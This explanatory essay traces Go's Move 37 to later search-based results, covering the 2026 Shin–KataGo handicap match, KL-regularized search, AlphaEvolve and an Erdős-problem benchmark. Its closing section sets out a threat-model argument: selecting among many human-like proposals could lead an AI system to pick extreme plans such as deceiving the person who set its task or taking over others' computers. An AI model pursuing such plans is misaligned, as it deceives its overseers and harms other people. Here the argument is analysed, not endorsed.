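Shin had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move on four consumer graphics cards and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Shin had never won a training game against an engine with a two-stone handicap, according to Yangcheng Evening News.

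In the first game, KataGo's second move approached Black's corner stone from three spaces away, where a human would normally have come closer or extended along the side. Hong Min-pyo, the coach of the South Korean national team, was commentating on television and said he had never seen the move in his life, according to Segye Ilbo's *신진서, 인공지능과 접바둑서 흑 불계패…2점 깔고도 역전 허용*. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* reports that Shin thought the move might have been about a one-point mistake, but that it made a month of preparation useless. Shin resigned after 245 moves.

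The move was apparently rare for KataGo too. Morse at first assumed that the organisers had switched on KataGo's mode for handicap games, which favours complicated moves that a weaker opponent might misplay. He says they hadn't, and that KataGo would almost never play such a move without it. He suggests that the small amount of randomness in KataGo's search could have produced the move, though he considers that extremely unlikely. Nobody has published the move's prior or visit counts, which would show whether the search found something good or made an odd choice.

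If Shin's estimate is right, the move was slightly worse than the alternatives and worked because he wasn't ready for it. Morse says Shin took it as a sign that KataGo was trying to exploit him, so he played too defensively and later fought when he shouldn't have. But Shin kept his lead into the middle of the game, and Yangcheng Evening News traces the collapse to a small error at move 90, so the surprise may have contributed to his defeat without deciding it.

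The second game went the other way, and Shin won by 4.5 points. KataGo opened with a long, complicated joseki that has come into Go since AlphaGo. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that Shin followed it for more than 50 moves without an error, and by the end a quarter of the board was settled. According to Morse, he had memorised the answers from KataGo itself. KataGo's search has no information about what its opponent has studied, so it could not allow for this. Settling so much of the board protected Shin's lead.

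He also won the third game, by 11.5 points, after deliberately leaving the opening he had practised with engines. He told Kyunghyang Shinmun, in *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다···인간의 ‘자유의지’ AI의 완벽함 깨*, that he had taken a path KataGo would know and he did not, and that he liked his position after the opening.

Three games are too few to measure the gap between humans and engines. Shin doubts that he could consistently beat KataGo with two stones, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Morse points out that FineArt, another strong program, wins about 90% of casual two-stone games against professionals, and that the organisers had turned off settings that would have made KataGo stronger. Still, some analysts had thought a human might need six stones. Park Jung-sang, a 9-dan professional who commentated on the match, told The Korea Times that even three stones would have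 been difficult for a human without ten years of learning from engines.

### Rarity depends on the date of the games

AlphaGo's policy network rated Move 37 as one that players who had never studied with a strong engine would be very unlikely to play. Professionals have since studied for years with programs such as KataGo, for which the move is an ordinary choice, so a network trained on their recent games would probably rate it much higher.

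Researchers could test this by training the same network twice, once on professional games from before 2016 and once on games from after 2018, and comparing the probabilities it gives to fifth-line shoulder hits. They would need to test other positions as well as the one from Seoul, because many players have studied that game and might remember the move.

In the first game of 2026, after humans had studied with engines for ten years, KataGo played a second move that a national coach had never encountered. This shows that there are still moves humans rarely play. But Shin thought this one was slightly bad, so it doesn't show whether many good moves remain for humans to discover.

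Game records after 2016 no longer reflect human judgement alone. When a professional plays 50 moves learned from KataGo, a network that imitates the player learns the results of KataGo's search along with the player's own habits. So a program that imitated the professionals of 2026 would probably propose, without searching, some moves that AlphaGo could find only by searching.

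## Search that is penalised for leaving human play

AlphaGo Zero improved without a human prior, but other researchers have tried to keep a program close to human play while it searches. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) wanted programs that play well but still choose moves people can understand and work with. They give the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow human drivers' convention rather than one it worked out for itself.

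The method penalises the program for departing from human choices, by an amount the researcher sets. Varying the penalty shows how much strength a search can gain while staying close to human play, which win rates alone do not measure.

### The price of an unlikely move

Let P(a) be the human prior's probability for move a, Q(a) the move's value on the scale from −1 to +1, and π(a) the probability with which the program will play it. The program chooses π to make this quantity as large as possible:

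Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(π‖P)

The sum is the average value of the program's moves. KL(π‖P) is the KL divergence, a measure of how far π departs from P:

KL(π‖P) = Σ π(a) · log(π(a) / P(a))

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows when π often picks moves that are very unlikely under P. λ is the penalty for each unit of divergence.

The best π has an exact form. Suppose the program shifts a tiny amount of probability from move A to move E. Per unit of probability shifted, the average value changes by Q(E) − Q(A), and the divergence changes by log(π(E)/P(E)) − log(π(A)/P(A)). At the best π no such shift can help, so the gain in value equals the cost:

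Q(E) − Q(A) = λ · [log(π(E)/P(E)) − log(π(A)/P(A))]

This has to hold for every pair of moves, which is only possible if

π(a) is proportional to P(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

So each move starts from its human prior, and the program multiplies that by a factor that rises steeply with the move's value. In the invented five-move position, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Move | Human prior | Value | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.03 | λ = 0.02 | λ = 0.01 |
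|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.575 | 0.339 | 0.110 | under 0.001 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.357 | 0.535 | 0.340 | 0.002 |
| C | 0.12 | −0.06 | 0.063 | 0.009 | 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| D | 0.029 | −0.60 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| E | 0.001 | 0.16 | 0.005 | 0.117 | 0.549 | 0.998 |

At λ = 0.1, the main change is that the program stops playing the blunder D. At 0.03 it plays B most often, a move humans play a quarter of the time. The rare move E becomes its most common choice only at about 0.02. As λ falls, the program improves first by choosing better among ordinary human moves and only later by playing moves that humans rarely choose.

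The same formula shows how much better a move like Move 37 would have to be to match the human favourite. If the favourite has a prior of 1/2 and the rare move a prior of 1/10,000, the rare move starts out 5,000 times less likely. The natural logarithm of 5,000 is about 8.5, so the two moves become equally likely when the rare one's value is higher by 8.5λ, which is 0.85 at λ = 0.1 and 0.085 at λ = 0.01. The table gives this lead in percentage points of winning chance, for these and other priors.

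| Prior of the rare move | Lead needed over the favourite | At λ = 0.1 | At λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.9 λ | 20 points | 2.0 points |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.2 λ | 31 points | 3.1 points |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.5 λ | 43 points | 4.3 points |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.1 λ | 66 points | 6.6 points |

At λ = 0.1, a move as rare as Move 37 can't overtake a favourite that wins 58% of the time, because it would need a win rate above 100%. At λ = 0.01, it needs a lead that an overlooked strong move might have. The required lead grows slowly with rarity. A move a hundred times rarer needs only another 4.6 λ, so this kind of penalty discourages very rare moves without ruling them out.

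The loss from staying close to human play is also limited. Jacob and colleagues prove that when both players in a two-player zero-sum game use their method, neither can gain more than λ · log(1/p) by switching to another strategy, where p is the smallest prior of any move. With p = 1/10,000 and λ = 0.01, the limit is 0.092, or about 4.6 percentage points of winning chance.

### The penalty inside ordinary tree search

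AlphaGo's selection rule has no penalty term, but it behaves as if it had one. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, studied the rule that AlphaGo shares with AlphaGo Zero and with AlphaZero, the later version that also learned chess. They show that the shares of simulations the search gives to each move approximate the solution of a problem very like the one above. The λ in that problem depends on the exploration constant c, the number of simulations N and the number of legal moves:

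λ = c · √N / (number of moves + N)

Once the search has run many more simulations than there are moves, λ is roughly c/√N, so each further simulation slightly reduces the penalty for departing from the prior. With c = 5, λ is about 0.05 after 10,000 simulations and 0.005 after a million.

The solution gives each move the probability λ · P(a) / (α − Q(a)), where the constant α makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) points out that these are the probabilities at which every move has the same score under the selection rule. The search approaches them because it always takes the move with the highest score, and each visit lowers that move's exploration bonus, so the scores even out.

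Tree search implicitly penalises KL(P‖π), whereas the method of Jacob and colleagues penalises KL(π‖P). The tree search penalty becomes large when the program neglects moves that humans often play, but it hardly increases when the program adds a move that humans never play, as long as the human moves keep some share. If a search gives half its simulations to a move with a prior of 1/10,000 and divides the rest as humans would, the penalty is 0.7λ under KL(P‖π) and 3.9λ under KL(π‖P).

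So a rare move needs a much smaller lead in tree search. If the other moves are all equally good and the favourite's prior is 1/2, the rare move has to be better than them by about 1.5 λ, however small its prior is. The low prior instead delays the search's first visit to the move.

The calculation for Move 37 is an example. Against a favourite with a prior of 0.4, a lead of half a percentage point was enough after 490,000 simulations, when λ was about 0.007. At the same λ, the method of Jacob and colleagues would have required a lead of about three percentage points. If KataGo's developer is right that other moves were about as good as Move 37, their search would almost certainly have played one of those instead.

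Jacob and colleagues say they chose their direction because it made the analysis easier, and that for their purposes the exact form of the penalty mattered less than having a reasonable one. This is plausible for average performance over ordinary positions, which is what they measured. But for moves that humans very rarely play, different forms of the penalty give quite different results.

Grill and colleagues also built a version of AlphaZero that uses the exact solution instead of the visit shares. It did better than the original on Atari games and simulated control tasks, especially with few simulations. When a search finds that a move is good, the exact solution changes at once, but the visit shares may take many more simulations to reflect it.

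### Stronger and more human-like at the same time

For chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used ordinary tree search and varied c to change the strength of the implicit penalty. David Wu, KataGo's main developer, led these experiments. In Go, the team trained a network on about 73,000 professional games from 1900 to 2014 and tested it on games from 2015 and 2016. In chess, they used the existing Maia networks, which imitate players of a particular rating on the online server Lichess. Each network was also trained on the same human games to estimate who would win, so unlike AlphaGo's search, their search used no evaluator trained by self-play.

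Each search ran 50 simulations. The λ in the table is calculated from c with the formula above, leaving out the number of moves, as Jacob and colleagues do for such short searches. "Wins" are against the same network without search, over 1,000 games. The chess columns are for players rated 1900 to 1999.

| c | λ | Go: professional moves predicted | Go: wins | Chess: moves predicted | Chess: wins |
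|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | – | 57.8% | – | 53.2% | – |
| 10 | 1.43 | 58.1% | 73.2% | 53.6% | 72.2% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 58.3% | 80.5% | 54.0% | 79.5% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 58.5% | 87.6% | 54.3% | 88.0% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 58.1% | 94.6% | 53.8% | 92.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 57.1% | 96.4% | 52.4% | 94.4% |

Loosening the penalty down to c = 2 made the program both stronger and better at predicting human moves. Below c = 2, the win rate kept rising but accuracy fell, dropping below that of the network without search between c = 1 and c = 0.5. The gains in accuracy are small, at most 0.7 points in Go and 1.1 in chess, but the standard errors are only about 0.1.

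Accuracy counts only whether the program's first choice was the human's move. Jacob and colleagues also measured how much probability the program gave to the human's move, using the same logarithmic penalty that trains imitation networks. In Go, the best setting was c = 5, which scored 1.359 (lower is better). At c = 1, search scored 1.391, slightly worse than the 1.388 without search. The program's probabilities for human moves therefore began to get worse before its first choices did.

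Accuracy started to fall sooner when the program was predicting weaker players. For chess players rated around 1100, search added at most 0.2 points, and search with c = 2 was already less accurate than no search. Jacob and colleagues suggest that stronger players plan more deeply and care more about small differences in value, so search resembles their play more closely. Search also helped more when players had more time to think. For players rated around 1900, it added 0.8 points in three-minute games and 2.2 points in games with 15 minutes plus 15 seconds a move.

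These results help answer a question left over from the early imitation networks: whether search makes an imitator stronger by finding moves that humans rarely play. In Go, at the setting where the program best predicted professionals' moves, it also won almost 88% of its games against the network without search. Search could therefore make the program much stronger without making its play less human overall.

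The program also had practically no chance to try moves like Move 37. With 50 simulations and c = 2, a move with a prior of 1/10,000 gets an exploration bonus of at most about 0.0014, far too small for the search to select it. The drop in accuracy at low c must have come from choosing differently among moves that humans consider. A longer search with the same c would have a lower λ and could move further from human play, but its value estimates would also improve, so these tests don't show how quickly its accuracy would fall.

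Small KataGo networks, ranging from strong amateur to superhuman level, predicted only 35% to 43% of professional moves. A search that starts from a policy trained on human games, and is penalised for departing from it, stays much closer to human play than a program trained without those games.

### Diplomacy, where the other players are human-like

Jacob and colleagues developed their explicit penalty for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time, and a player is unlikely to win without help from others. The researchers used the "no-press" version, in which players can't talk to each other.

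Tree search of AlphaGo's kind doesn't work when players move simultaneously. The program, piKL-HedgeBot, works as follows on each turn:

1. A network trained on human games supplies up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player.
2. The program simulates the turn 512 times. Each simulated player gradually favours the orders that would have earned more against what the others chose, while the penalty pulls it back towards the human prior.
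3. A value network, also trained on human games, scores the position after each simulated turn.
4. The program plays according to the average of the probabilities it used for its own orders over all the simulations.

The researchers then tested one copy of the program against six copies of the imitation network, where an equal share of the score would be about 14.3%. At λ = 0.1, it predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as much. At λ = 0.001, it predicted humans less well, but it still beat the same kind of search without a penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy.

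In these experiments, loosening the penalty always increased the win rate in Go and chess. In Diplomacy, a slight penalty made the program stronger, because search without a penalty is based on the assumption that the other players reason the same way, which predicts their moves poorly when they behave like humans.

In a tournament where each game drew its seven players at random from a pool of eight programs, the penalised program averaged 32.9%, against 31.3% for the unpenalised search and 7.9% for the imitation network. The standard errors are 0.7 points for each search program and 0.4 for the imitation network, so the penalised program's lead over the unpenalised search could be luck, but its lead over the imitation network is far too large to be.

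The program considered at most 30 sets of orders per player, all of them likely, so it could not choose an order that the human network rated as extremely unlikely, even with no penalty (λ = 0). These experiments therefore don't test whether better strategies exist among such orders.

### KataGo's model of human players

In July 2024 the KataGo project released a network trained on many human games to predict players' moves. According to *KataGo v1.15.x*, the announcement on a Go forum, users can set the rank of the player it imitates, or have it imitate professional play from a given year, as far back as 1800.

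According to the KataGo release notes, the human network normally runs alongside KataGo's usual one, so a user can combine human-like proposals with a strong program's judgement. One of the supplied configurations imitates a 5-kyu amateur. The project describes another as giving "possibly mildly-superhuman" play that keeps some human style, but offers no measurements of how human-like that play is.

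A user could find out whether moves like Move 37 have become more common by setting the network to professional play in 2015 and then in 2023, and comparing the probabilities it gives to a fifth-line shoulder hit. Because the network has a year setting, the user would not need to train two separate ones.

### Search results help to predict professionals

Jacob and colleagues found that a little search made a network better at predicting professionals' moves. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, tested the same idea with a much stronger evaluator. His system leaves the human prior unchanged and searches its most likely moves with a separate engine. A small network then uses the search results to adjust the human probabilities. To measure what the search adds, Carlson trained two versions on the same data, one with the search results and one without.

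In Go, the human prior was KataGo's human network, and the search used one of KataGo's smaller self-play networks. The table shows how much the search results reduced the log loss in predicting human moves.

| Players | Improvement from search results | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| KGS amateurs, 5 to 6 dan, 2005–2015 | −0.12% | −0.26% to 0.01% |
| KGS amateurs, 7 dan and above, 2005–2015 | 0.04% | −0.11% to 0.17% |
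| Professionals, 2014–2015 | 1.82% | 1.17% to 2.45% |
| Professionals, 2025 | 2.22% | 1.56% to 2.91% |

The search results helped with professionals but made no measurable difference for amateurs. The improvement was almost as large for the professionals of 2014 and 2015, who had never studied with superhuman engines, as for those of 2025, so memorised engine moves can't explain most of it.

The comparison between amateurs and professionals is weaker than it looks in the table. For the amateurs' positions, Carlson ran one search of 100 simulations shared among 24 candidate moves, and the search reached only about a third of them. For the professionals' positions, he searched each of 16 candidates separately with 150 simulations. The better search results for the professionals' positions might account for some of the difference, and Carlson warns against treating the amateur result as proof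 that there is no effect. The comparison between the two groups of professionals doesn't have this problem.

In chess, where he combined the Maia-3 network with the engine Stockfish, the improvement from search rose from 2.3% for players rated 2800–2900 to 9.6% for those rated above 3000. He had no search results for players below 2500, so the chess experiment can't show whether weaker players differ.

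All of the improvement in Go came from positions where the professional played the search's top choice, which were about 36% of the positions from 2025. In the other positions, the search results made the predictions slightly worse. A split like this is almost inevitable, because raising the probability of the search's choice improves the prediction when the human plays that move and worsens it otherwise. The useful result is that the gains outweighed the losses for professionals.

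The most informative cases are the 3,453 positions from 2025 in which the human network's favourite move was a mistake that lost at least one point. Carlson reports that professionals avoided the mistake 63% of the time, and writes that they overwhelmingly did so by playing the search's choice. But by his own counts they played the search's choice in only 523 of these positions (15%), so if the 63% refers to the same positions, they usually avoided the mistake by playing some third move.

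Some of the moves that search finds are ones strong humans also find. A network trained to predict moves in a single step copies a professional's first impressions better than the calculation that follows. It can therefore underestimate how often professionals play a move that takes calculation to find, and search sometimes corrects this by supplying the calculation. This makes a low prior a less reliable sign that humans would overlook a move. It doesn't explain Move 37's low prior, though, because that move surprised professionals.

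Like the Diplomacy program, Carlson's system only adjusts moves that the human network already ranks highly. A move with a prior of 1/10,000 would very probably fall outside the 16 candidates. His results therefore show how search and strong humans agree about the moves humans are most likely to play, but almost nothing about moves as rare as Move 37.

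## Search over language-model proposals in mathematics and programming

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next word, based on the words so far, and writes by picking one word at a time. The first stage of its training resembles that of AlphaGo's policy network, but uses human text instead of game records. In both cases, the network is penalized for giving a low probability to what the human chose. After that stage, the model proposes text that a person might have written. A program that scores many such proposals and keeps the best is searching a human-like distribution, as AlphaGo did.

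In mathematics and programming, a computer can score proposals exactly by running code or checking every step of a formal proof. Go programs lacked this advantage, because their value networks tended to misjudge the same moves that their policy networks neglected. But exact scoring only helps once the model has proposed something that works.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) was an early system of this kind. A language model rewrote one short Python function, a program scored each version, and the better versions went back to the model as examples. It found new solutions to the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible from a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. It needed millions of proposals, and larger language models didn't help.

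Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe FunSearch's successor, which can change whole files of code. The user supplies an evaluation program, a starting program, which can be crude, and optional background such as equations or papers. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

1. It picks one earlier program from a database to improve, and several others as inspiration.
2. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores and the user's instructions.
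3. A language model replies with a change to the code.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the change and runs the evaluation program on the result. It can start with easy tests, so that weak candidates drop out early.
5. It stores the new program and its scores in the database for later rounds.

Two Gemini 2.0 models carried out the third step, with the faster one supplying most of the proposals and the stronger one supplying occasional better ones. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of proposals, so it can use about 100 hours of computing to evaluate each one.

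As in the published AlphaGo, the search does not retrain the network that makes the proposals. But AlphaEvolve's prompts include some of the best programs found so far, so the model's proposals change as the search goes on. The search can therefore reach programs that the model would almost never write in one attempt. Suppose a solution needs ten improvements, one after another, and each appears in one proposal out of 100. A model that had to produce all ten at once would succeed about once in 10^20 attempts. If the evaluator detects each improvement and the next proposals build on it, the search needs about 1,000 proposals on average.

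This kind of search works only if partial progress raises the score. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on several, but it sometimes struggled when the score did not rise smoothly towards a solution. Similarly, Leela Chess Zero missed its checkmate in five moves because its evaluator gave the right and wrong first moves almost the same value.

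For most of these problems, Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve write programs that search for a solution instead of stating one. Each program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best solution found so far, and may try millions of candidates. The language model writes only the search method, and a conventional numerical search finds the solution, so the solution need not resemble anything the model would have written.

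### A multiplication recipe that anyone can check

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns the multiplication of matrices, rectangular grids of numbers. The textbook method multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method for 2×2 matrices that uses 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice multiplies 4×4 matrices with 49. AlphaEvolve developed a search program that found a method with 48 for 4×4 matrices of complex numbers. Novikov and colleagues call it the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting in 56 years.

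The algorithm is a list of 48 products, each multiplying a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix by a weighted sum of entries from the second. Each of the 16 entries of the answer is a weighted sum of these products. Expanding these sums gives 4,096 coefficients, which must all match the definition of matrix multiplication. A program can check them in exact arithmetic, so verifying the algorithm doesn't require trusting the language model.

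The method uses about 2% fewer multiplications, and the saving compounds when a large matrix is split repeatedly into 4×4 blocks. For matrices with about a million rows and columns, ten rounds of splitting save about 19% of the multiplications compared with Strassen's method. A June 2025 follow-up, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, removed the need for complex numbers. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version with 48 multiplications and 204 other operations, but reports no measured gain in speed.

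Search can also use approximate scores if an exact check follows. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), AlphaEvolve rewrote a program that looks for better limits on how fast the number of operations needed to multiply matrices grows with their size. Each version ran for about five hours on one GPU, using rounded arithmetic. The researchers then recomputed the final limit in exact fractions, so even if rounding errors misled the search, they could not produce a false result.

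### Variety in the proposals, and work on the evaluator

AlphaGo played better when the weaker of its two policy networks guided the search, and DeepMind suggested that human moves offered more variety. Georgiev and colleagues found something similar when they compared a strong language model with one that cost about 15 times less per unit of text read and 30 times less per unit written. On one fairly simple problem, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but was the most economical way to beat the published record, at a few dollars. On a harder problem, it did not find the most elaborate solutions.

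Runs that used only strong models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheap one as well. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that different models propose different approaches, so even a worse model adds variety. As with AlphaGo, this explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested the effect of variety separately from the other differences between the models.

Building the evaluator also takes human work. Georgiev and colleagues needed a few hours on average to set up a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring that led it to valid solutions. These findings are compatible, since one member of Georgiev's team had helped build AlphaEvolve and many of the team's problems came with an obvious number to maximise. Scientists whose goals are harder to express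 as a score have to work out what the score should reward.

### Drawing many answers from the same model

The simplest search asks a model the same question many times, without reusing earlier candidates, and keeps any answer that passes a check. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) tested this method with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each, and 56% at least once in 250 attempts. The best single-attempt score of any system was 43%.

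Across several models and kinds of task, the share of problems solved often rose by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in samples, and it kept rising over four orders of magnitude. This suggests that problems differ enormously in their chance of being solved by a single sample. If that chance is p, the search will probably solve the problem within a few times 1/p samples, and further samples add nothing. For the share to keep rising steadily, there must therefore be problems with smaller and smaller values of p.

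As an invented example, take a set with equal numbers of problems of four kinds, which the model solves once in 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 samples. These are the shares it would solve:

| Samples per problem | Share solved at least once |
|---|---|
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 91% |

The steady growth eventually stops in this example because no problem has a chance below one in 10,000. In a real set, the experiments cannot distinguish a problem that the model has a one-in-a-billion chance of solving from one it would never solve.

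Rare correct answers are also useless without a way to recognise them. In place of an automatic check, the researchers tried taking the model's most common answer and using a reward model, a network trained to score answers. With both methods, accuracy stopped improving after several hundred samples. A majority vote discards a correct answer that appears once in a thousand samples, however many samples it counts. The 56% on SWE-bench Lite also depends on the benchmark's own tests, and a programmer fixing a new bug would have to write similar tests first.

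### Sixty-eight Erdős problems on a budget

Companies usually announce the mathematical problems that their models have solved without saying how many they tried. Epoch AI, which researches AI progress, set up a test in which the full list of attempts is known. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős (1913–1996), and in August 2026 it listed 652 as open. For the test, Bloom chose 68 conjectures that he considered among the hardest and most interesting (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*).

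A model had to prove or disprove each of the 68 problems in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A separate checker accepted a submission only if it proved exactly the original statement from the permitted axioms. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time, and could test partial proofs during the attempt. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and four other models solved none.

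Epoch had first metered Astra at another model's prices, about half its own, so its failed attempts really cost $545 to $572 each. One of the problems it solved in that run had cost $405, and Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score. They also ran further attempts with larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems:

| Problem | Subject | Result | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
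|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Colouring infinite graphs | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside graphs | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Sizes of graphs that avoid a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

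Erdős's Problem 1 dates from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work, and their largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that with n numbers the largest must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Earlier mathematicians had pushed that fraction down to about 0.22, and Astra's proof refutes the conjecture by showing that it can be as small as one likes.

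The five solutions cost over $220,000 in computing, or about $44,000 each, compared with about $10,000 each in the benchmark run. Most of the extra money went to failed attempts. Astra made 172 attempts at 56 other problems, between two and five at each, and solved none. If its average chance of success in those attempts had been 2%, it would have failed all 172 only about 3% of the time, so the average was probably lower. Astra may still be able to solve some of these problems. It solved problems 548 and 571 in one of three attempts each, and at that success rate it would fail three attempts in a row about 30% of the time.

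Each attempt here is a long search with feedback, so the chance that an attempt succeeds also depends on the budget. Requiring a formal proof also makes success rarer. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an 18-page proof of another Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalised. Astra may have found correct arguments that it could not formalise in Lean within the budget.

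Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by people and AI systems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release that month. *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), an account by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that an unreleased OpenAI model tried about 4,000 open problems, mostly with a single prompt, and produced 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI later withdrew three of the manuscripts. The model used about three hours of computing per solution found, which can't be compared with Epoch's dollar budgets without knowing the hardware.

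At least five of the newly solved problems must have been among the 56 that Astra had repeatedly failed to solve, since only seven others remained. Astra may have been very unlikely to produce their solutions, and whatever solved them much more likely to. Similarly, AlphaGo's policy network gave Move 37 a probability of one in ten thousand, while KataGo's gave it about one in four.

### Later results called "Move 37"

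On the tenth anniversary of the Seoul match, Hassabis (2026) wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaEvolve "had its own Move 37 moment" when it found the new way to multiply matrices. The Wall Street Journal marked the anniversary in August. According to the Arabic-language news site El Balad, the newspaper argued that such unexpected solutions, once extraordinary, had become familiar in fields from medicine to programming.

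Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, a note by a Cornell University lecturer on reinforcement learning, makes the comparison more carefully. She counts AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements, and AlphaTensor, an earlier program for matrix multiplication, among the systems that specialised AlphaGo's method. To her, AlphaEvolve does not seem to descend conceptually from AlphaGo, despite its name.

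The table compares Move 37 with three recent results. The last is a counterexample that the mathematician Levent Alpöge found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. It disproves the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about when certain functions can be reversed.

| Result | Estimated chance that a human would choose it | How anyone can judge it | Gain over human work |
|---|---|---|---|
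| Move 37 | About 1 in 10,000 | Stronger engines, which can err | Probably close to zero |
| 48-multiplication recipe | None published | Exact calculation | One multiplication fewer |
| Disproof of Erdős problem 1 | None published | Lean proof checker | Settled a question from 1931 |
| Jacobian counterexample | None published | Exact calculation | Settled a question from 1939 |

All three newer results, like AlphaGo's, came from combining a learned model that proposes candidates with a way to test them. They are better established than Move 37 because their correctness doesn't depend on a program's judgement. But Move 37 came with an estimate of how likely a human was to choose it, and none of the newer results has one. Mathematicians had not found these solutions for decades, which shows that they were hard to find but doesn't provide such an estimate, because many people may never have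 tried seriously or may have lacked the computing power.

Search can also produce unexpected results by checking many candidates. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* quotes the mathematician Andrew Blumberg, who was not surprised by the Jacobian counterexample because there are a great many polynomials, and machines can check them more easily than people can. On that view, the result is more like a successful search through a long list than a choice that experts would have rejected.

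The probability that a language model assigns to a text would also not show how unusual its idea is for humans. A Go player chooses among at most 361 points, so a probability of one in ten thousand is unusual for a good move. A text is a long series of choices, and if a model gives each word a probability of one in ten, even a dull paragraph of 100 words has a probability of 10^−100. Researchers would have to group together all the texts that express the same idea and measure how often a model trained only on human writing produces any of them.

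### Models trained on more than human writing

Such a measurement would also need a model trained only to predict human text, and developers now train their models further. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* explains that mathematics suits this further training because answers are right or wrong, so a model can learn from its mistakes. Hassabis writes that the latest Gemini models use some of the techniques of AlphaGo and AlphaZero. Training on whether answers are correct makes successful lines of reasoning more probable, whether or not a person would have written them, as self-play did for moves in AlphaGo's second policy network.

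Problem 74 was open, and Erdős and his colleagues had expected the conjecture to be true. Astra, given tools and several hours, disproved it in all six attempts, using three different arguments. These arguments may still have been rare among the model's first ideas, since each attempt allowed many tries and the proof checker rejected the faulty ones. Running the same attempts with a version of the model from before its further training would show how much of the success came from search and how much from proposals that were no longer human-like.

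## From a Go move to the plans of AI systems

Move 37 can also be used in an argument about AI systems that make plans, because language models, like AlphaGo's policy network, start from what a person might do. In the version of the argument below, an extreme plan is one that reaches its goal by means people would almost never use, such as deceiving the person who set the task or taking over other people's computers.

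1. An AI system trained on human text proposes plans about as often as humans would propose them.
2. Extreme plans are rare among these proposals.
3. A selection process scores many proposals and keeps the one that looks most likely to succeed.
4. Some extreme plans are more likely to succeed than the ordinary ones.
5. So, given enough proposals, the system will choose an extreme plan that a human would almost never have chosen.

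AlphaGo is a real example of premises 1 to 3, since its search chose a move that its human-imitating policy network had rated very unlikely. It supports premise 4 much less, because Move 37 was probably no better than several other moves.

### The dispute over human-like plans

Some writers think that training on human material makes extreme plans unlikely. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, consider language agents, which are programs that repeatedly call a language model to pursue a goal written in ordinary language. They argue that such an agent behaves as if it had beliefs and desires and made plans to satisfy them, so people can predict it with the everyday psychology they use to predict each other.

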